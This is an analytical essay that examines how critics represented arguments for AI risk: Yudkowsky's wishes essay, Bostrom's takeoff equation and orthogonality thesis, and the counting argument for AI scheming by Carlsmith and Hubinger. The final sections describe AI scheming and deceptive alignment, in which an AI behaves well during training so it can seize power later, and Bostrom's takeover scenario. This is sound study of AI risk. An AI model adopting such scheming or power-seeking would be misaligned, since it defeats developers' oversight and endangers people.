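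3. Human values are complex.
4. So giving an AI human values will take a lot of work.

Barnett's objection works only against the argument from pointing. He denies its first premise, because a function that rates outcomes would make even very complex values easy to refer to. In the argument from chance, nobody succeeds in pointing an AI at anything, so having such a function wouldn't help.

An imaginary dialogue in the same thread makes this clearer. Alice wants to grow beef in a vat, and needs cells with about 500 particular gene variants. Bob tells her that someone has published a score for rating genomes, so her target is now simple to state. Alice replies that she still has no way to get the variants into the cells. A reader objected that the comparison was fair for 2007 but not now, since researchers have several plausible plans for steering an AI by using what it has learned about human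 values. Unlike Barnett's objection, this one challenges the argument from chance, which depends on nobody knowing how to steer an AI.

Another commenter attacked the argument from chance with arithmetic. Suppose it takes N bits to specify human values, and the process in effect picks a string of N bits at random. There are 2ᴺ such strings, so the chance of hitting the right one is

1 / 2ᴺ.

For N = 20 this is 1 in 1,048,576, or about one in a million. Even a crude goal such as making people smile would take more than 20 bits to specify, since someone would have to define a person and a smile. An AI is therefore very unlikely to arrive by chance at almost any goal that people choose in advance, simple or complex. This conclusion barely depends on the complexity of human values, which was the essay's whole subject.

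Yudkowsky had come close to conceding this. He used 13,333 bits as an illustrative figure and said that anything from a hundred bits to a billion is approximately the same problem. The chance is about 1 in 10³⁰ at 100 bits and about 1 in 10⁴⁰¹⁴ at 13,333 bits, and both are negligible. His argument only needs values to be too complex to arise by luck, and the essay establishes far more than that. The more important premise is that nobody can steer the process, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

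Complexity matters again if developers have some control over the goal. Suppose they can set 1,000 bits correctly and must leave the rest to chance. A goal of 1,005 bits then has a 1 in 32 chance of coming out right, while one of 13,333 bits still has almost no chance. The commenter who did the arithmetic suggested a repair along these lines, but suspected that it was just the argument from pointing again. It probably is, because developers have to get more bits right when the goal is longer, and Barnett can again offer his function as a shortcut.

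The arithmetic also assumes that exactly one string will do. If one string in every 32 were good enough, the chance would be 1 in 32 however large N was. The argument from chance therefore needs another premise, that most values close to ours would still lead somewhere terrible. The essay gives this premise some support, because every patched wish in it goes wrong. Yudkowsky defended it more directly elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes him as claiming that if someone begins to mutate a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI creates with it falls off rapidly. Carlsmith says the best argument he has seen for this is that a slightly wrong measure can fail badly under a wide enough search, but he doesn't find it conclusive. He also cites Katja Grace, who observes that Yudkowsky's examples, such as a future with no boredom or no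 consciousness, are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong.

It isn't clear which of the two arguments Yudkowsky had in mind, and he may well have believed both. Barnett's best evidence is an Arbital page on the complexity of value. According to this page, building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were simple to encode, but in fact "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". That sounds like the argument from pointing. Yet Barnett had accepted, a year earlier, a short summary of the dispute in which Yudkowsky argues from chance. Yudkowsky said in 2024 that he made no claim in the essay about how hard it is to get the bits into an AI's preferences. For all he had argued there, it might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. He is right about the essay, which contains only the opening step that both arguments share.

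### Overruling the author

In a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a reader argued that Yudkowsky isn't the best authority on his own old posts. He said that someone who read them in 2024 knows what is in them better than someone who read them in 2008, and that the same applies to an author relying on his memory of something he wrote more than ten years ago. This reader had found the essay a "glorious parable about AI and genies" and, citing "Death of the Author and all," refused to give up that reading just because Yudkowsky now described the essay as a point about algorithmic complexity.

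In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes argued that readers should stop treating a writer's intentions as the key to a text. The essay remains contentious, and Joshua Landy (2017), in *The Most Overrated Article of All Time*, calls it a mess of unclear claims, weak arguments and contradictions. But the argument about Alice and Bob is a sensible point about memory that doesn't depend on Barthes, and it applies to anything a person can check by rereading.

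A reader may know an old essay's sentences better than its author does, but the author may remember things that were never on the page, such as what people were arguing about at the time. A commenter who defended Yudkowsky recalled that when he wrote "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", people were proposing to solve the problem of AI ethics with their favourite moral system, or by having a machine track smiling faces. Showing that short wishes fail is a good answer to those proposals, but a reader who comes to the essay after using ChatGPT could easily take it for a prediction about chatbots. In his later note, Yudkowsky also points out that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI. That argument rests on the text rather than on his memory, so any reader can check it.

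Ignoring what the author meant also weakens some criticisms of him. A reviewer of Barnett's post mentioned the note when discussing how people fail to notice that they have changed their minds. That is a criticism of Yudkowsky himself, so it needs evidence of what he used to believe. Someone who sets aside the author's intent can read the essay as a parable about AI, but can't use that reading to show that Yudkowsky believed something in 2007 and later forgot it.

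### How others used the essay

Barnett also said that many people had long taken the essay to explain part of why alignment is hard. The note can't count against that claim, and the evidence supports it. Yudkowsky linked to the essay from the list of positions on AI that he wrote for Hanson in December 2008. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), a video version of the essay, appeared eight days before Barnett's post. Its catalogue description presents the Outcome Pump as showing why it is so hard to specify human values to a powerful optimiser. It also includes the claim that nobody knows how to make AIs follow such complex goals, which goes beyond anything Yudkowsky argued in 2007.

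An earlier retelling may help to explain the misreading that annoyed Yudkowsky. *Value is complex and fragile*, an online introduction to the subject, warns that a mind that didn't evolve with ours won't share our common sense and "wouldn't know what not to do". It then advises readers who picture an advanced AI as a super-butler to imagine an Outcome Pump instead, and tells the story of the burning building. Taken literally, the warning is the claim about understanding that Yudkowsky says he never made, though its writer was trying to pass on his argument. Critics who learned the story this way didn't invent their reading, but they should quote the retelling when they object to it.

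## Bostrom's Superintelligence as numbered premises and an equation

Yudkowsky's critics had to piece his larger argument together from essays, talks and comments. Bostrom (2014) set out his in one long book, *Superintelligence*, but his caution makes it harder to pin down. He wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong, and that he had placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately. People who want to test the argument usually reduce it to a few numbered premises first, which removes most of these qualifiers.

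Bostrom's summary has three parts. The first superintelligence might get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. It could easily have a final goal that means nothing to us. And almost any final goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and eliminate threats, a claim he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Since people are made of useful atoms and might get in the way, he concludes that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He describes this as the outlines of an argument and admits it has loose ends.

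### Benthall's nine propositions

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, broke the book down into numbered propositions to refute it. The table compares his propositions with what Bostrom wrote.

| | Benthall's proposition | Bostrom's version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently superior intelligence will have a decisive strategic advantage and settle the fate of the world | The first superintelligence "might well" get one | Hedged |
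| 2 | An intelligence explosion will probably bring that advantage | In a fast takeoff, two projects are unlikely to take off together | Stated, for a fast takeoff |
| 3 | Intelligence grows at the rate of optimization power divided by recalcitrance | The same, but "merely qualitative" | Hedged |
| 4 | A self-improving system adds to its own optimization power, so growth accelerates if recalcitrance is low enough | Much the same, once the system does most of the work | Stated |
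| 5 | Any intelligent system will want more intelligence | A wide variety will, but some might prefer less | Hedged |
| 6 | A machine is unlikely to share human values | Without special effort, it "may" have a random or crude goal | Hedged |
| 7 | Machines probably have lower recalcitrance than humans, because of the physical properties of computers | It "seems low", partly because of software and ready-made text | Hedged |
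| 8 | Exponential growth is an intelligence explosion and will lead to a decisive advantage | Implied, in Benthall's view | Supplied |
| 9 | Becoming more intelligent partly means predicting better | Benthall's own conjecture | Supplied |

Benthall deserves credit for saying that propositions 8 and 9 are additions. He is less careful with proposition 5, where he changes Bostrom's "a wide variety" to "any". Bostrom listed cases in which an agent would not want to be smarter, for example because it can rely on expert advice or because extra thinking would use too many resources. He said an agent would put a very high value on improving itself if it had nearly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. That special case matters most for the argument, so Benthall's change makes the claim easier to attack without making the argument any stronger.

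Proposition 8 is more problematic. Bostrom defined an intelligence explosion by how little time it takes to get from modest abilities to radical superintelligence. He didn't say that the growth had to be exponential, and exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion in his sense. If the world economy kept growing at its recent pace, for example, it would be about 4.8 times as rich by 2050, as he pointed out in his first chapter.

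### The growth equation

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether it comes from the system itself or from people. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's equation is

dI/dt = O/R.

Bostrom worked through two cases in which the system supplies much or all of the effort. In the first, recalcitrance is constant and intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and outside effort alone had been doubling the system's capability every 18 months. When the system begins to contribute as much as everyone else, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and its capability mathematically becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom said both cases were only illustrations, but he claimed that the feedback "tends strongly to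 make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been".

Benthall objected that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, since a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search for harder ones. He showed that if optimization power and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear. In that case, he wrote, there would be no intelligence explosion.

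The simplest version of his model sets O equal to I and starts with I = 1. One unit of time is then how long the system would take to double its intelligence if it kept improving at its starting rate. The table adds a harder case, in which recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence. The table also gives the time each system needs to become a thousand times as intelligent, the increase Bostrom used in his own example.

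| Recalcitrance | Equation | Intelligence at time t | Thousandfold growth, if the unit is a day | If the unit is a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | dI/dt = I | eᵗ | 7 days | 7 minutes |
| R = I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 2.7 years | 17 hours |
| R = I² | dI/dt = 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | About 1,370 years | 11 months |

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Linear growth can therefore be a fast or a moderate takeoff, depending on whether the unit of time is a minute or a day. Benthall needs proposition 8, or something like it, to conclude that linear growth rules out an explosion, and he supplied that proposition himself.

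His model even supports Bostrom's modest claim about feedback. Suppose recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence but the system contributes nothing, so that O stays at 1. The equation becomes dI/dt = 1/I, and thousandfold growth takes about 1,370 years if the unit of time is a day. When the system contributes all its intelligence to the effort, the same growth takes 2.7 years, so feedback makes the takeoff far faster.

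Benthall was also wrong to write that Bostrom "does not mention" the possibility that recalcitrance increases with intelligence. On the page after the equation, Bostrom wrote that people often make the easiest improvements first, which leads to diminishing returns, or "increasing recalcitrance". Later in the chapter, he said that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided optimization power grew quickly enough.

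But part of the objection still holds. Bostrom wrote that self-improvement leads to explosive growth for "a fairly wide range" of recalcitrance curves, yet recalcitrance doesn't rise in either of his worked examples. He also made a stronger claim than the one about feedback. Near the start of the chapter he wrote that a takeoff, if it happens, "will likely be explosive", and near the end that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one. He would be wrong about that if recalcitrance rose steeply around the human level. Benthall showed what would follow from a steep rise, but he still had to give a reason to expect one.

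Whether growth is "linear" also depends on how intelligence is measured. In *Superintelligence 6*, a thread from LessWrong's reading group on the book, a commenter asks how anyone could compare the intelligence of three computers. One might say that a computer is twice as smart because it works out twice as many square roots in the same time, or that it is smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If I rises by one every day, growth is linear, but someone who scores the same system by 2ᴵ will see its score double daily.

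Bostrom avoided this problem by calling the equation qualitative, and Benthall noted that Bostrom gave no units. The number of days a system takes to become superintelligent doesn't depend on the scale, which is one reason to define a takeoff by its length, as Bostrom did.

### Limits on prediction

Benthall's reason for expecting a steep rise comes from the mathematics of prediction. He assumes that a predicting machine uses Bayes' rule, which tells it how far to believe a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

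P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, the probability the machine assigned to H before it received the data. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if H were true, and P(D) is how probable they are overall. A weather program that works this way can improve by calculating the answer more accurately, calculating it faster, starting from a better prior or collecting better data.

Benthall argued that accuracy can't improve beyond perfection and that speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. A machine also has no intelligent way to change its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever the machine did not learn from data. The remaining ways to improve are better hardware and better data, which the machine can't get just by rewriting itself. He concluded that purely algorithmic self-improvement is too limited to cause an intelligence explosion.

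The limits are real, but Benthall didn't show that a machine of human ability would be near them. If a program takes an hour to do a calculation that its hardware could do in a second, it can still become 3,600 times faster. Bostrom had also said that growth would slow as a system approached the physical limits of computing.

Benthall's argument also leaves out most of what Bostrom expected to drive a takeoff. Bostrom thought the first human-level AI's algorithms might be hard to improve, but that its owners could buy it more computers, and that if it read at a computer's speed, it could master everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Benthall set aside such hardware and data as depending on the machine's surroundings, and asked only what a system could do through self-modification. Bostrom had never accepted that restriction. Benthall admitted that his argument was not decisive.

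A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* made a better objection, which was that an AI would probably need to read most of the internet to reach human level, and its makers would already have given it as much cheap hardware as they could use. Those sources of sudden growth would be gone by the time the takeoff started. This objection addresses what Bostrom wrote, because he expected that an AI that reached human level before it could digest the internet would progress faster once it did. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text well before the models could do most human work.

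The commenter inferred that the case for a fast takeoff must rest on a huge increase in optimization power, "as I think Bostrom intends", and judged that case too weak. This is a fair way to criticise a book, because the commenter marked the reading as a guess and did not claim that the conclusion was false.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that an AI is not bound to be good. If it were, the speed of its takeoff would matter less. He first stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) and repeated it in the book with small changes. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. More or less any point on the graph is a possible agent, so a superintelligence could in principle want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

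Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also distinguished intelligence from rationality, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

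Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood what was right would feel moved to do it. Bostrom answered that this could be true without refuting the orthogonality thesis, since a machine might plan very well while lacking whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. He also said that the thesis concerned logical possibility. It doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

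### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the case for existential risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accepted both premises but thought each used "intelligence" in a different sense and was true only in that sense. When people call superintelligence a realistic prospect, they imagine something like a human mind with more of every ability, which Müller and Cannon called general intelligence. When people say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises,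 the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then tried to repair the argument by using one sense throughout. If both premises meant general intelligence, they doubted the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, and a mind far better than ours should be able to do the same. If both premises meant instrumental intelligence, they doubted that the AI would be such a threat. A chess program deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realise, for instance, that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. They asked why an AI that could step back that far wouldn't also question whether winning at chess is worth so much. They called the line between these two thoughts arbitrary.

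Cannon also presented the argument on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and invited readers to find mistakes. Their paper is one of very few scholarly critiques, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper reconstructs sceptics' arguments without attributing the premises to anyone in particular.

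### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had commented on a draft of Müller and Cannon's paper, replied within months. Häggström (2021) argued in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He went through the four ways they had suggested an AI might keep a bad goal: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.

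He rejected two of these immediately. He argued that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, since people can, and that an AI that had really changed its goal would act on the new one, since an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thought it was uncertain how often an AI would stop to reflect, which left the question of whether it would change its goal when it did.

Like Yudkowsky on Arbital, Häggström argued that a paperclip maximizer would normally keep its goal, because switching to another one, such as protecting ecosystems, would lead to fewer paperclips. But he described an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as a Swedish mountain, if the maximizer becomes an environmentalist. The maximizer agrees because it calculates that this will lead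 to more paperclips.

This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. However widely it thinks, an AI that chooses its actions by their usefulness for chess has a reason to take over the electricity supply, since that would help it win, but usually has no reason to give up the goal of winning.

Häggström saw that he was assuming an AI with a stable final goal. He acknowledged that his argument would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. He called this combination of views the Moral Realism Tall Order and conceded that his reasoning would be somewhat circular as a reply to someone who accepted it. But he thought it unlikely to be true, so some risk would remain, and Müller and Cannon's conclusion is only that there is a risk. In a footnote, he put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next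 century at roughly 10%.

Häggström also corrected Müller and Cannon's claim that nobody who warns of existential risk holds that human extinction might be ethically best but sad for humans. He pointed to a passage in *Superintelligence* that comes close to this view. In it, Bostrom considers what should happen if the right thing to do were to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, which would mean replacing us with something better at feeling it. He suggests devoting almost all of the universe to this purpose and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. Bostrom was exploring this possibility without endorsing it.

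### Whether Bostrom equivocated

Müller and Cannon did find two definitions in Bostrom. Early in the book, he tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". When he states the orthogonality thesis, he writes that by intelligence "we here mean" something like skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. The word "here" suggests he knew he was using a narrower sense.

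Using a word in two senses ruins an argument only if the argument depends on both. We can check this by using the narrower definition throughout. Bostrom would then be saying that a machine far better than any human at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, in nearly every subject, might escape our control. That is at least as plausible as his original claim. Benthall lists the abilities that Bostrom thought would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A machine could excel at all of these without evaluating whether it should use them.

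Bostrom also allowed that a dangerous AI could understand ethics and reflect on goals. He described a machine that pursues its goal of making people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. He wrote that it may well understand that its makers meant something else, but its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant. He also listed reasons an agent might have for changing its own final goals, such as winning the trust of possible partners.

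So the charge of equivocation fails against Bostrom, although it is a fair objection to anyone who uses the broad definition in the orthogonality thesis without defending the thesis in that form. The better question behind the charge is whether a mind that is good at everything would tend to drop a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon answered that humans sometimes do. That gives some reason for hope, but there is still a risk if an AI might not drop its goal.

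Müller and Cannon's two-premise version also leaves out the instrumental convergence thesis, the third part of Bostrom's summary. Without that thesis, the argument doesn't explain why an AI whose goal is to count sand would hurt anyone. They discuss the thesis later, as an attempt to explain how instrumental intelligence could become dangerous. If they had made it a premise, readers could have seen from the start that the danger Bostrom describes comes from skill at reaching goals.

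### From possible goals to likely ones

Another gap in the two-premise version is that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible outcome need not be a serious risk. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of a "switcheroo", in which they defend the claim that hostile AI is possible and then act as if they had shown it to be likely. Goertzel (2015) makes a similar complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book.

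The complaint is only partly fair to Bostrom, because he gave a separate argument about likelihood. He thought that a simple, meaningless goal would be easier for people to program and for an AI to learn than a goal such as human flourishing, so he expected a programmer in a hurry to get an AI working to tend to choose a simple goal. He concluded that the first superintelligence might have such a goal unless someone made a special effort to prevent this.

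That argument may be wrong, because it assumes that programmers install a goal, whereas developers train language models on human writing and human feedback. But this objection is easy to miss in Müller and Cannon's version, where the only premise about goals concerns what is possible. That premise is hard to deny, and it replaces a less certain claim that a critic would do better to attack.

### Restoring the hedges

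Taking out words like "might" changes how much a conclusion claims. Benthall's overall story uses six of his propositions: the machine wants to be smarter, it can improve itself easily, its growth accelerates, it pulls ahead, it decides the world's fate and it doesn't share our values. Suppose someone thinks each step is 80% likely if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

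She would be right to worry, even though she thinks the story probably won't come true. If a critic persuades her that one of the steps is only 40% likely, the probability of all six falls to 13%. That is useful to know, but it doesn't refute her view. Someone who had asserted all six steps without qualification would have to give up the argument if they accepted the same criticism.

Bostrom can't use the general admission in his preface to disown a sentence that turns out to be wrong, because he also told readers that he had chosen his qualifiers with care. He wrote that a takeoff would "likely" be explosive, so evidence that an explosive takeoff was unlikely would count against his claim.

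An objection to a supplied premise counts against the author only if the author needs that premise. Bostrom doesn't need proposition 8, so Benthall can't refute him by describing growth that is slower than exponential. But Bostrom's claim that a takeoff will probably be explosive does require recalcitrance to stay low enough, for long enough, relative to the effort going into the system. He never quantified this condition, and he admitted that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was not well understood. Benthall's equations make it much easier to see how much depends on that shape. If researchers found that recalcitrance rises steeply around the human level, Bostrom's forecast would be much less plausible, but it would still be wrong to say that he had overlooked the possibility.

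## Who holds the counting argument for AI scheming

Scheming is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other goals later. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because a great many possible goals would lead a trained AI to scheme and only a few would lead it to do well in training without scheming. In a dispute about scheming that began in February 2024, the critics quoted their source accurately, unlike Benthall, who changed Bostrom's wording when he turned *Superintelligence* into propositions. Readers still objected that the critics had attributed to their source an argument he didn't hold.

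### Carlsmith's two versions

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines developers who reward an AI for getting gold coins within an "episode", the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. An AI that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It might want gold coins during the episode, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because any of these could give it a reason to play along now and act later. The argument has four steps:

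1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward.
2. Schemers can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. In this sense, there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls the direct move from the third step to the fourth the "strict counting argument" and says he isn't sure how to make sense of it. The most natural interpretation assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the individual models. He doubts this, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might matter to the training process. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio isn't much help if Bob prefers Mexican food.

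The shorter "hazy counting argument" is that there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so without some further reason to think training won't select a schemer, we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it will. Carlsmith calls this "unprincipled and informal" but says it is the version that actually moves him. It still depends partly on the number of goals. An AI could behave well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but he wouldn't give that possibility significant weight, since it depends on one peculiar goal.

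Someone can explain an argument without believing it, give it weight by letting it raise their estimate of how likely the conclusion is, or endorse it by holding that its premises are true and support the conclusion as stated. Carlsmith explains the strict argument and gives weight to the hazy one. His remarks about the strict argument's last step show that he doesn't endorse it. He also puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI somewhat better than humans, trained by the standard methods of the time. That figure doesn't by itself show that he rejects the strict argument, because its conclusion holds only "other things equal", and he thought some other things were not equal, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

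### Belrose and Pope's critique

Three months later, Belrose and Pope (2024) set out to debunk the argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They introduced it with "In Carlsmith's words" and quoted the four steps from the summary of his report, stopping just before the paragraph in which he gives his own view of them.

Belrose and Pope argue that anyone who infers "a schemer is likely" from "there are more schemers" relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should assign equal probability to every possible outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. They reject the rule because its answers depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. For example, if the only two outcomes are that an event happens and that it doesn't, the rule gives any event a 50% chance.

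Suppose 100 possible goals would all lead to top marks in training, and an AI with any of 99 of them would be a schemer. The chance of getting a schemer depends on how much probability we assign to each goal.

| Spread of probability | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Every goal is equally likely | 99% |
| The two kinds of AI are equally likely | 50% |
| The non-scheming goal is 1,024 times as likely as each scheming goal | 9% |
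| Each scheming goal is 1,024 times as likely as the non-scheming goal | 99.999% |

Every row has 99 scheming goals, so we can't decide which row to believe by counting them. We need to know something about training.

Carlsmith had made much the same point. In a footnote, he said that the space of possible goals seems to need "an actual measure rather than a 'count'". He also gave an example, with a ratio he admitted he had made up, in which there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of training can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, provided that training favours a non-schemer enough to justify those steps. A friend had told him that training a very large model might take more than a million steps.

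Belrose and Pope added a comparison with overfitting, which happens when a neural network matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. Their parody has the same form as the original argument: networks that do well on new data have to implement fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can do almost anything on new data. More networks therefore overfit, so we should expect training to select one that does.

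They tried this on a network that learned to add four-digit numbers, an example from Ethan Caballero and colleagues. There are 100 million pairs of numbers (counting from 0000) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

19,999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. That leaves 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 assignments that get all the training problems right, and only one of them gets every other sum right too. Anyone who thought these assignments equally likely would expect the network to fail at new sums, but such networks do learn to add, even though bad networks can exist. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data.

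This is strong evidence that training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data. It counts heavily against the strict argument if that argument is about functions. Whether it is about functions became the main point of dispute with Hubinger.

Belrose and Pope make a plainer mistake in their introduction, where they write that, on this argument, a non-schemer's motivations "must be benign by definition". Carlsmith had only said that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. His non-schemers include AIs that learned the wrong goal and AIs that care only about reward, and he warned that non-schemers can also be misaligned and dangerous. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison with overfitting, but it makes Carlsmith's first premise sound much stranger than it is.

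### Whether Carlsmith endorsed it

One commenter on LessWrong objected that Carlsmith was only explaining the quoted argument, not endorsing it. The commenter acknowledged that the hazy version came up later in the essay, but thought the point too important to leave out of the beginning. Belrose and Pope knew Carlsmith's view before they published. Near the end of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they report that he read a draft and emphasised that he found the hazy argument the most compelling.

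The authors replied that they were arguing against counting arguments in general, and in particular against treating an even spread of probability as a safe default. They thought this covered the hazy version too. They saw little difference in structure between it and the strict version, which they said was at least precise.

Their reply concerns whether the hazy argument works. Even if it fails for the same reason as the strict one, someone who reads "In Carlsmith's words" above the strict argument will probably think Carlsmith believes the strict argument. The reply also depends on a premise they supplied. Carlsmith had written that counting possible goals "doesn't translate immediately into a uniform distribution" over individual models. Belrose and Pope can answer that the number of ways to become a schemer would be irrelevant if he weren't spreading probability over them. That is true,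 but the spread can be very uneven. In the example with 100 goals, the non-scheming goal could be 297 times as likely as each of the other 99, and the chance of a schemer would still be 25%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the upper end of Belrose and Pope's own estimate, the non-scheming goal would have to be about 99,000 times as likely. The hazy argument therefore assumes only that training doesn't favour non-schemers too strongly, which may be false but is a weaker assumption than the one they attacked.

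The objector also oversimplified Carlsmith's position. Carlsmith said that "something in the vicinity" of the argument accounted for a substantial portion of his belief in scheming, so he was doing more than explaining it. He also said that some version of it lay behind most of the other arguments he knew of, or at least the ones he found most compelling. Belrose and Pope quote that remark in a footnote, and it gave them good reason to target counting arguments. They could have avoided the objection with a sentence saying that Carlsmith doubts the last step and gives weight to a looser version.

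### Carlsmith's reply

In his comment, Carlsmith welcomed the essay and didn't object to the quotation. But he rejected Belrose and Pope's claim to have surveyed the main arguments for scheming. His report includes two others, about the path training takes from one model to the next, and he didn't think they just restated the counting argument.

He then restated the hazy argument and made one of its premises explicit. He wasn't sure what sorts of goals training favours, but he had no strong reason to think it actively favours non-scheming ones. In 2023 he had expressed this by saying that scheming deserves weight "absent some additional story". The new wording is clearer and consistent with the old text, so readers can accept it as what he meant all along.

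Carlsmith conceded that the argument wasn't very rigorous, but asked why the essay should reassure him, and returned to the example of Bob. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to put a high probability on Chinese. Now suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, though the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but Carlsmith doubted that this should much change our guess about his dinner. Similarly, it may have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had checked, and learning that networks rarely overfit badly needn't make us confident that they won't scheme.

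This is a good answer to the parody of the hazy argument. The parody's conclusion is only that overfitting deserved substantial weight, and a possibility can deserve weight and still not come true. But the comparison with Bob is a little too favourable to Carlsmith. Bob's taste in food may have nothing to do with his liking for golf, whereas a single training process shapes both how a network handles new sums and what goals it has. Training's success at avoiding overfitting could therefore be a sign that it avoids schemers too.

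Carlsmith said he would happily pay counting arguments less attention if we had evidence that training disfavours schemers. But he wanted to know what trait training favours that schemers lack. He argued that it can't simply be consistency between training data and new data, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Belrose and Pope had listed some reasons why training might disfavour schemers and promised to say more about them in a later post.

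### Hubinger's Christs, Luthers and Pascals

When the same commenter called the comparison with overfitting a strawman, the authors' side cited Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who coined "inner alignment", as someone who had made the argument in earnest. Carlsmith had already named Hubinger and Mark Xu in a footnote as examples of people who make the argument.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk he gave to several audiences, Hubinger (2022) tried to show that machine learning produces "deceptive alignment", roughly his term for scheming, by default. He compared AIs that do what their developers want to people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants, and Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, would rather do something else but follows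 it to stay out of hell.

Hubinger then asked how many there are of each. He thought there was "essentially only one" Christ, since there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, and "a huge number of Pascals", because a Pascal can care about anything at all. He inferred that a Pascal probably takes fewer bits to specify. Hubinger called this a counting argument and offered it "as a first pass" at working out which kind of AI is simplest. He believed the conclusion he was arguing for, though he also gave other arguments and conceded that speed counts against schemers because they have to do extra reasoning.

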